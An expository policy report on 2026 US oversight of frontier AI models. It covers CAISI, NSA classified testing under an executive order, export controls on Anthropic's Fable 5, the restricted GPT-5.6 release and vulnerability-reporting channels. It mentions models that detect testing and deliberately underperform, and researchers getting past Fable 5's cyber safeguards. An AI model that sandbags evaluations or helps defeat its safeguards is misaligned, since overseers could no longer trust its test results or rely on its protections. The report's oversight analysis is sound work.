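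A week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who would review the most powerful models and how much the public would see. On June 26, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, asking them to let CAISI resume publishing. Budd (2026) argued that public results help outside researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

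The Associated Press was too broad when it wrote in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research". The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments appeared in July, after the reported halt. NIST also lists a report on GLM-5.3, a model that Z.ai released in August, and guidance documents from October and November. The public does not have CAISI's assessments of new American models. The AI Safety Institute published some in 2024, when it and its British counterpart jointly tested Anthropic and OpenAI models before release. Such assessments would be more useful to a hospital or bank deciding how to prepare for the next model than a report on a Chinese model that is several months behind.

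By mid-October the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it as the industry's primary point of contact for testing. The center is to lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to work with the Defense Department and intelligence agencies on methods. The renaming therefore did not reduce its formal responsibilities, but the center had lost influence. Transformer reports that it was only peripherally involved in that summer's decisions about particular American models.

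The Associated Press then reported on November 8 that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It relied on two former government officials who knew of the conversations and would not be named. The article doesn't identify the office, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics fear political staff could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

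The report relies on two anonymous former officials, which is enough to take it seriously but not to show that anyone has changed a test result. The arrangement is possible because the center has few protections. It sits inside NIST, under NIST's director, although the Associated Press calls it an "independent" division of Commerce. No statute sets out its responsibilities, so its staff would have no law specific to the center to cite if the White House wanted a result kept quiet.

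### How the NSA became a tester of AI models

The NSA's involvement began with defending the government's own systems. General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, announced an AI Security Center in September 2023, according to Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). The center brought together the agency's scattered work on AI security. It was also meant to develop evaluation methods and ways of managing risk, according to U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*. It was intended for the military, the intelligence agencies and the companies that supply them. The NSA now calls it the Super Intelligence Security Center and says it is for much the same users.

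More capable models gave the agency a wider role. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws that the company kept it from general release. On May 4, one day before CAISI announced its three new agreements, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the National Cyber Director's office was meeting technology companies and discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI used by federal, state and local government. Later in May, Nextgov's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported that the NSA would probably handle classified testing before release.

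Machine Brief's *White House's AI Plan* summarises a Washington Post report of a struggle between the intelligence agencies and Commerce. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called it "insane" to deny intelligence agencies early access, but thought Commerce should also have a say. Executive Order 14409 settled most of the dispute in the NSA's favour by letting its director decide which models are covered.

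The tests are classified benchmarks (scored sets of tasks), and developers may learn the results "as appropriate". Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes a post by Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation. He objected that developers can decline the program but not the "covered" label.

He is right about models already on sale, which the NSA can test like any other customer. For an unreleased model, the agency would normally need the developer's help to run the benchmark. The objection also matters less while the label imposes no legal duties, although a buyer or an insurer might well treat it as a warning.

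An earlier draft of the order would have given the government up to 90 days with a covered model instead of 30. Trump called off the signing of that draft hours before the ceremony, saying he did not want to get in the way of the US lead over China. David Sacks, who had reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying releases. CAISI needed about three weeks to assess GLM-5.2 after its release, so 30 days is workable for a set of benchmarks but leaves testers little time to investigate a surprising result.

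Trusted partners are organisations that get a model before the public does, chiefly so that they can fix weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic set the precedent by giving a preview of Mythos to 150 organisations involved in cyber defense. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, counted roughly 100 organisations with access by early August and found no published rules on how to qualify. She calls this "industrial policy without accountability", because researchers and smaller firms have no standing to negotiate for access. Exclusion is also a security problem, because a small water company without early access runs much of the same software as a large one that has it, but has less time to repair it.

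### The unpublished framework of August 2026

On August 4, just after the order's deadline, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies reviewed a draft of the framework in Washington. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only companies that might take part would see the details, but could not tell whether the text was final. The same day, Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, wrote that the text was final. CBS News (2026) also described the framework as finalised in August, and reported on September 10 that the White House had still not released it.

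Outsiders therefore know the framework mainly through the order and a few reports. The framework excludes open-weight models, as the White House told major developers in August. On the same day, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was urging the world to adopt American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

The exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds, because a test before release is the last chance to catch a problem in a model that anyone can copy. The immediate harm may be small because the strongest American models are closed, but it would grow if Cairncross succeeded in making open American models competitive. The public still doesn't know the threshold, which companies have joined, or what happens if the NSA and a developer disagree about a result.

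Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said at a conference in Bethesda, Maryland, in August that "we want access to all the models" and that the agency was talking extensively with frontier model companies. He did not name the companies or say whether any had shared an unreleased model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) points out that "access" could mean using a company's ordinary service, running a copy on government machines or testing the security of classified networks. Kosiba was talking about both models the NSA wants to use and models it wants to check, and most objections to the agency's role start from that combination.

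### Which agency is better suited to the work?

The first argument for the NSA is its staff's expertise. They break into foreign networks and defend American ones, so they can judge whether a model's attack would work against a real target or only in an exercise. They also know which techniques China, Russia and other adversaries already have. A model that repeats those techniques is less alarming than one that goes beyond them, and a tester without access to intelligence may not be able to tell the difference. NSA staff also have the clearances to test models on secret examples, which developers cannot have used in training. Budd, who wanted CAISI to publish more, still praised the NSA's "world-class" expertise.

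CAISI's staff know more about the models themselves. Transformer reports that people in Washington widely regard them as some of the best technical talent in the government. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on making models follow human intentions. This expertise matters because someone who has spent a career on hacking may not notice when a model detects that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms.

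Each agency has something the other needs, which is a good reason for them to cooperate, as Budd asked. In October, the NSA (2026) joined CAISI and CISA in issuing the guidance on control incidents, but that guidance is written for companies and does not cover how the NSA and CAISI divide tests or share results.

The most obvious weakness of the NSA's programme is that it leaves out chemical and biological weapons, which CAISI does work on. In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark built in partnership with CAISI to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported. In November CAISI released draft guidance on measuring "uplift", which is how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)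 invites comments on the draft until February 22, 2027.

But a worrying result from CAISI has no formal consequence. It cannot make a model "covered", and CAISI cannot delay a release. CAISI also has less funding than the NSA, about $15 million, even though it has a broader remit and the NSA looks at only one danger.

Critics object most often to the framework's secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the decision not to publish it "baffling" and wrote that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology. The best defense of secrecy is that a published test soon stops working, because developers could train models to pass it, deliberately or not. Foreign governments could also learn from it which attacks worry the United States.

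De Mooy accepts that some technical details should stay classified but wants the government to publish the procedure. She compares it with export controls, under which officials have long published thresholds for encryption and computer hardware while keeping their assessment methods secret. Under a similar system, developers would know which categories of capability trigger a review, when the review period starts and how to appeal. The public would get yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed and with what outcome, and very little of what was published would help a foreign spy.

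Her proposal to allow a model's release once the review period ends is more debatable. It would stop officials from delaying a release indefinitely, but it could also allow one just as testers found something serious. After that point, she would let the government restrict the model only if officials could identify a legal power to do so.

### The NSA's conflict of interest

The NSA protects American systems and also breaks into foreign ones. If it finds a flaw in software that both Americans and their adversaries use, it can tell the maker and protect everyone, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy. This problem long predates AI, but a model that finds many flaws makes it worse. According to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One, the agency is already using Mythos experimentally to test the defenses of US military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese,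 Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

The NSA's interest in spying could affect its judgement as a tester. An official who values a model as a weapon has a reason to want a long period of exclusive access, or a short list of trusted partners, so that fewer targets fix their vulnerabilities. The NSA also belongs to the Defense Department, which was in a legal dispute with Anthropic in 2026 over limits on military use of the company's models. No public evidence shows that the interest in spying or the dispute has influenced a test, but such evidence would be hard to find because the tests are classified.

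The government already handles the older form of this conflict through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. An agency that discovers a software flaw unknown to the public must normally submit it to a board with members from about ten departments and agencies. The board decides whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw secret for intelligence, military or police use. Under the charter the White House published in November 2017, members should favour disclosure unless there is an overriding reason against it. They consider how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do and how useful the flaw would be to spies. If they can't agree, they vote. At least once a year, they must reconsider every flaw they have kept secret. Commerce, Treasury, Homeland Security and the NSA all have seats, and the NSA also acts as the board's secretariat.

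If the NSA tests a new model and the model finds an unknown flaw in a popular browser, this process should apply, because the agency now knows about the flaw. But the charter makes an exception where an agreement with a private partner, such as a non-disclosure agreement, restricts what the government may reveal. The agency then reports the flaw to the chair of the board instead of putting it through the full review. The NSA's terms with AI developers are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether they contain such restrictions.

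A board that discusses flaws individually also could not keep up with the number that AI models can find. In 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws after reviews under the process, according to an unclassified report by the Director of National Intelligence. Breaking Defense writes that Mythos and similar models can discover thousands. The board would have to sort flaws in batches or leave more of the decisions to the agency that submitted them.

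Most importantly, the process doesn't cover capabilities. The charter covers weaknesses in information systems and excludes the misuse of features that work as intended. A model that can break into hospital networks is not itself a weakness in those networks. If the NSA learned of such a model, the board could rule on each flaw the model had found, but no one would have to ask the board whether to warn hospitals about the model. A method for getting around a model's safeguards fits the charter better, since the model is an information system, but an agency could argue that this too is only misuse of a feature.

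The NSA's defenders can fairly say that its two roles inform each other and that it discloses serious flaws. In January 2020 it reported a dangerous flaw in Windows to Microsoft and publicly took credit. Its critics can point to an earlier Windows flaw, which the agency used for years before its tool for exploiting the flaw leaked and criminals built that tool into the 2017 WannaCry attack. The executive order offers only a limited check on the NSA, because the consultation it requires on covered models doesn't cover how the agency uses a model after testing it.

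### A lawsuit and proposals for outside assessors

In September, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that litigates over abuses of government power, criticised the secrecy of the testing framework as federal agencies faced a public-records lawsuit over it. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* (Hale, 2026) reported unproven allegations that the administration could be using the framework to hide corruption and manipulation of AI. Public-records law exempts properly classified material and many business secrets, so even a successful suit is unlikely to reveal the benchmarks. It is more likely to produce unclassified material, such as correspondence with companies or the rules for choosing trusted partners.

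The order has the NSA's director help set the standard and then decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants to separate these two jobs. Its paper *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, proposes using federally funded research and development centers as third-party assessors, while the agencies would keep the final decision. These centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, are non-profit organisations that work for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA.

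This would let a second set of experts catch mistakes without making the benchmarks public. It would do less about the conflict of interest, because the Defense Department would choose the assessors, and several of the proposed centers already work closely with the agencies whose judgement they would be checking. Liu counts those relationships as an advantage, and they do help with speed and security. But an assessor that gets most of its income from the Defense Department may still hesitate to tell the department's own intelligence agency that it is wrong. The extra step would also take up part of an already short 30-day period.

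Congress could also make CAISI strong enough to act as a counterweight. Some members want to write its duties into law and give it more money, which would make it harder for a White House to sideline. They have also discussed moving it out of NIST, because Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with testing products for danger. Transformer reports that the Energy, State and Defense departments have come up as possible homes. The Energy Department has supercomputers and nuclear expertise. Moving the center to Defense would bring it closer to the NSA's skills, but would put the civilian tester and the intelligence agency under the same cabinet secretary.

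## What has the government done after learning that a model was dangerous?

In 2026 the government was concerned about the hacking ability of three sets of powerful AI models, and it responded differently to each. It let Anthropic decide who could use Claude Mythos Preview, although the White House opposed one expansion. It used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which took Fable 5 off the market for 18 days. It then asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. None of the models went through Executive Order 14409's testing framework, which officials did not finish until August.

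### Claude Mythos Preview

Within a few weeks of testing, Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the software's makers. Every major operating system and web browser had some of these flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The model found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

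- **Late March:** Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft blog post about the model.
- **April 7:** Anthropic announced the model and said it would not release it generally. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software.
- **April 17:** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met White House officials.
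- **April 29:** The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed a plan to expand access to 120 companies.
- **May 7 and 8:** Anthropic briefed the chief information officers of federal agencies. A briefing for the House Homeland Security Committee followed in mid-May.
- **June 2:** Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 the same day.

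Anthropic made the main decisions itself, based on its own tests. It reported flaws to the people who maintain the affected software. It also published cryptographic hashes for many of the flaws that were still unpatched. A hash is a string of characters that lets Anthropic prove later what it knew without revealing the flaw now. Anthropic also released a 244-page safety document and briefed British and US officials, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*.

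Anthropic told Platformer that it had briefed senior US officials, CISA and CAISI before the announcement (*Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*). Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that co-founder Jack Clark explained that "the government has to know about this stuff". Anthropic also offered to help the government evaluate the model, but Platformer could not establish whether anyone had accepted.

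Much of the official reaction was about access. The White House wanted the government to have more access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026), but less than two weeks later it opposed wider access for companies. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributed the opposition to worries about security and computing capacity. At the time, no AI-specific order gave the White House a say in who used the model. The June expansion was larger than the one the White House had opposed. Anthropic said it followed several weeks of work with partners that included the US government, but neither Anthropic nor the White House has explained what changed.

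The partners' results support the warning, although AI companies are often suspected of exaggerating dangers to advertise their products. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by early June. Repairs were much slower. In mid-April, Cyber Daily reported that 99% of the flaws Mythos had discovered were still unpatched. The early warning gave a head start only to the defenders that a private company chose.

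### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for trusted organisations doing defensive security work.

- **June 9:** Anthropic released both.
- **June 11:** Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.
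- **June 12:** Officials spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, and it refused. At 5:21 p.m. it received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring foreign nationals from both products. By 10 p.m. it had shut them down.
- **June 26:** Lutnick let listed "trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 again.
- **June 30:** Commerce withdrew the controls, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

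Amazon's finding reached the government partly by luck. Jassy mentioned it to White House officials on a call scheduled about something else, and they suggested he tell Bessent, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that Amazon and at least five other companies then called various senior officials. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the planned release and had met no objection.

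Bessent does not oversee AI testing. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not moving urgently enough. Lutnick signed the order, although ten days earlier Executive Order 14409 had given Commerce only a consulting role.

The order applied to foreign nationals anywhere, including those working for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence.

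The evidence for such a drastic step was thin. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tried, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic wanted the restrictions lifted, so its tests are not neutral. But CyberScoop reported that an outside expert who had seen some of the research called the restrictions "heavy handed" and "misguided".

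Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of Commerce, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have reached that view only after June 12. No assessment has been published, so outsiders can't tell what Commerce knew when it acted.

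The restriction led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about semiconductor exports to China. Using one for an AI model was new. Lutnick cited two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other, a regulation, covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

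Neither fits the order well. The regulation is aimed at particular countries, but Lutnick's order covered foreigners from every country. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely through the cloud is not an export if the user receives no source code or other controlled technology. People who use Fable 5 send questions and get answers, but never receive the model's weights.

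Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers, so access eventually gives away the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that argument weak. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program too, yet the rules do not treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The essay calls the order's legal basis "novel and uncertain".

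On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never rule on the order.

Bloomberg, not the government, published the June 12 letter four days later and reported that Lutnick had threatened Anthropic with criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for his evidence, his criteria for lifting the restriction and the name of the person who would decide. Their letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies. Kessler later confirmed that there was no interagency review and said that the law did not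 require one for this kind of letter.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI was already working with the administration before Commerce acted against Anthropic.

- **Late May:** OpenAI began showing GPT-5.6 to the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met White House officials in early June.
- **June 24:** Altman discussed the release with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.
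- **June 26:** OpenAI released it to about 20 companies.
- **July 7:** OpenAI announced a date for general release, after more testing by CAISI.
- **July 9:** Everyone else got access.

Cairncross's office and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Its source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of the safeguards.

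OpenAI's published test results were less alarming. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that the strongest version of the model found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the components of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore rated the model below "Critical", the highest level of cyber danger in its own safety policy. It also acknowledged that such tests can't capture every way people might use a model.

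Officials cited no legal power, and OpenAI complied without an order. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not to need the government's approval for each customer. OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process should not become the default, because it keeps the best tools from the people defending computer systems.

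After the general release, Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the administration, and he called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He didn't specify the changes in that account. If they fixed real weaknesses, other developers could have learned from them.

### Has voluntary review become licensing?

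In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration now sets the standards for powerful models and decides who gets early access and when the public can have them. It says that no single step created a licensing system, but that together the steps amount to one. It also argues that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer, so OpenAI's consent was voluntary in name only. The think tank accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It objects to a president doing this in secret and without explicit authority from Congress.

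Critics elsewhere on the political spectrum agree about the effect. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, calls the system "de facto involuntary licensing" and argues that even the administration does not know what a company must do to pass. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* supports government oversight of truly dangerous models but objects that the June decision involved no formal tests or agreed thresholds.

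The administration mainly responds by citing a clause in Executive Order 14409, under which Section 3 authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. When news outlets reported that OpenAI had received a "green light", a White House official told Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models (*Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI itself had described getting a green light from the government, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

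The clause is also narrower than the official's answer suggests. It limits what Section 3 authorises, but does not stop Commerce from using powers it already has under another law. Commerce used such powers ten days after Trump signed the order, and the letter to Anthropic expressly required a licence. According to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress in July that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers that ignore the order's voluntary process, and that developers now know this. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies are entirely free to decide.

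Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the administration could not lawfully create a general permit system without an existing statute or a new law from Congress, and that courts would quickly block any attempt to do so. The executive order invokes no such statute. But the article points out that a voluntary process can still control the market, because the order doesn't limit how long a model may be restricted to "trusted partners". Large developers may accept the process because it gives them official approval and makes it harder for smaller rivals to compete.

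The critics are right about June. For 18 days Anthropic could not offer its product to foreigners without a licence, and in practice could not offer it to anyone. The GPT-5.6 case is weaker evidence of coercion because OpenAI was cooperating before the order against Anthropic, although by late June it had seen what could happen to a company that refused.

It is less clear that these two cases created a lasting system. Officials had not yet built the order's testing process, and both companies described the arrangements as unsettled. A normal licensing system would also have an application, published criteria and a way to appeal. The August framework may contain some of these, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the administration still had not released it. Outsiders can't confidently call the current system licensing until they know what happens when a developer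 declines a request under that framework.

On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear process set by statute. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, also called for a law on testing and approving frontier models.

### Does reporting a danger put a company at risk?

Anthropic told the government about Mythos Preview in April, and two months later Commerce restricted the company's next models. OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6 for a month and then had to limit its launch. A developer that kept quiet about a similar model might have released it without interference. Companies that conclude this have a commercial reason to withhold findings, or to avoid tests that might produce them.

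The Fable 5 case supports this worry less than it first appears to, because Commerce acted after a report from Amazon, not Anthropic. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, a forum post, suggests that Anthropic invited government scrutiny by talking so openly about Mythos's hacking skills. That is plausible, but there is no public evidence that officials would have treated Amazon's report differently if Anthropic had said less.

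The case shows that a report can have consequences that whoever made it did not ask for. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, but Commerce restricted only Anthropic's. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business, but it also develops its own, so it was reporting a competitor. There is no public evidence that Amazon acted in bad faith, but officials who receive such a report need some way to check it before they act.

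The visible changes in behaviour so far have been towards more reporting. When Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share its threat intelligence with the government before publishing it. It also said it would join the clearinghouse and give officials earlier access to models and safeguards. It opened a programme for outside researchers to report ways around Fable 5's cyber safeguards.

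These commitments are weak evidence of what a company would volunteer without pressure. Fable 5 was still offline on June 26, when Lutnick's letter already mentioned Anthropic's promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The opposite effect, that companies are now hiding dangers, remains conjecture. *The Cobra Effect Comes for AI*, an opinion article in Rational Standard, says the order taught the industry that "transparency is a liability", but this is an argument about incentives. No developer is publicly known to have suppressed a finding because of what happened to Anthropic, which is only mildly reassuring because a company that did so would try to hide it. The Super Intelligence Force complained in October about late notification, which suggests that companies can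 be slow to report, but not that fear of restrictions is the reason.

Reporting would be less risky for companies if the government responded more predictably. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft rates jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack and how easy they are to discover. Judging by Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. The scale would help companies decide what to fix first, but it would not protect a company that reports a problem unless officials also agreed to follow it.

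Once a model is on sale, a developer that stays silent about a problem takes a risk, because customers, researchers and competitors can find it too and tell the government first, as Amazon did. The developer may do better to report the problem early, along with a fix. Before release, outsiders usually can't test the model, so a developer that says nothing is much less likely to be found out. But a warning at that stage would give defenders the most time.

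## Where can a dangerous finding be reported today?

Where to report a dangerous finding depends on what it is. Someone who discovers a software flaw can report it to a federal platform whose staff handle such reports every day. But if the finding is that a model already on sale gives beginners real help with a dangerous biological task, the finder can write to several offices, none of which has to act on the report.

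Suppose three researchers at an American university recruit volunteers with no laboratory training and ask them to plan such a task. Some volunteers have only a search engine. The others also have a popular frontier model, and they do much better. Nobody makes anything dangerous or is harmed. The researchers want the developer to strengthen the model's safeguards, and they want DNA suppliers and health officials to know about the problem, but they don't want to publish their findings.

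The university's ethics board reviewed and approved the study because it involved human volunteers, but the board may never have discussed who should be told about a dangerous result. Its job is to protect the volunteers. Under federal rules on human research, such boards should not count the long-range effects of applying a study's results as risks of the study.

CAISI and the FBI are the natural federal offices to contact first. CAISI tests models for biological dangers and has staff who would understand the finding. Each FBI field office has a weapons of mass destruction coordinator who keeps in touch with local universities and laboratories. Neither CAISI nor the FBI has a legal duty to assess the finding or pass it on. CAISI works mainly through its agreements with developers. The FBI looks for people planning crimes, and the team has no evidence that anyone is planning one.

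### Gold Eagle and the VINCE platform

The best-equipped federal channel is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. Trump ordered it in June, and it opened on July 14, 2026, twelve days after the order's deadline. The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle was already receiving reports of flaws from many industries and deciding which were most urgent.

Gold Eagle's software handles AI-assisted reports, which arrive in large numbers. It checks whether each flaw is real and whether someone has already reported it. Reports that qualify for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, as Jamison (2026) explains in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. The finder, the maker of the flawed software and a case manager can work on the problem privately there. Conventional reports go straight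 to VINCE.

CISA wants all new vulnerability reports to go through its VINCE-NT platform, according to *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026). CISA hosts and manages VINCE-NT itself, and launched it on September 17, 2026 to replace VINCE, according to *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026). Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute built VINCE in 2020, and its CERT Coordination Center hosted it. The new platform has clearer forms and better tools for sorting urgent cases and coordinating several companies at once.

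Carnegie Mellon's CERT/CC would consider stepping in if a maker had stopped answering (typically for about two weeks), if a flaw affected several makers or could cause damage nationwide, or if the finder wanted to stay anonymous. In August the institute still expected automated tools to sort reports and send them to the center's analysts. It is unclear how much of that work remains at Carnegie Mellon now that CISA runs the platform.

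It is also unclear who leads Gold Eagle. At launch, the administration had not specified which agency would run it day to day, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). By September, the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) listed Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department as joint managers. CISA probably does much of the practical work, since the cases end up on its platform.

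Security experts have criticised Treasury's role. Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that disclosure depends on trust, and that Treasury has neither the mission nor the relationships to handle it. Most researchers with a flaw to report have dealt with CERT/CC or CISA before, but few have with Treasury. Treasury does have a reason to be involved, because large banks were among the first users of Mythos.

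Moussouris also warned that reports could wait weeks or months because CERT/CC could not afford enough analysts. CISA's takeover of the platform may not help much, because the agency has lost many staff. Theft is another risk, because the platform holds details of many unpatched flaws in one place. In July officials told The Record that they were still building a way to distribute those details without leaks.

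Alex Stamos, the security chief at the software firm Corridor, sees no need for the clearinghouse, because private groups already do the work well and Congress gave the public part to CISA. Dan Lorenc, whose company Chainguard runs one of those private projects, sees a use for a federal channel when a flaw needs national coordination, though he expects most people to keep reporting to the software's maker first.

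The legal protection for companies that take part is temporary. In June the Center for Cybersecurity Policy listed confidentiality and liability among the questions the executive order left open. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) found no official guidance on confidentiality by late July. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) reported that a cybersecurity lawyer warned that month that a bank reporting to Gold Eagle could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits.

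Companies can rely partly on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields them from some lawsuits, antitrust claims and regulatory action when they share information about cyber threats and defenses. A stopgap measure extends these protections only until December 11, 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Banks and utilities want Congress to extend them through 2035.

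None of this helps the university team, because VINCE-NT handles flaws that could receive an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and a model's knowledge of biology doesn't qualify. If the team had found a bug in the developer's servers that let outsiders copy the model's weights, it could have opened a case the same day.

### CISA's playbook for sharing AI information

CISA has a separate voluntary scheme for AI. According to CISA, its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published in January 2025, guides AI providers, developers and adopters on sharing AI-related cybersecurity information with the agency and its partners. A typical report would describe an attack on a company's AI system. The playbook sets no legal deadline, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty.

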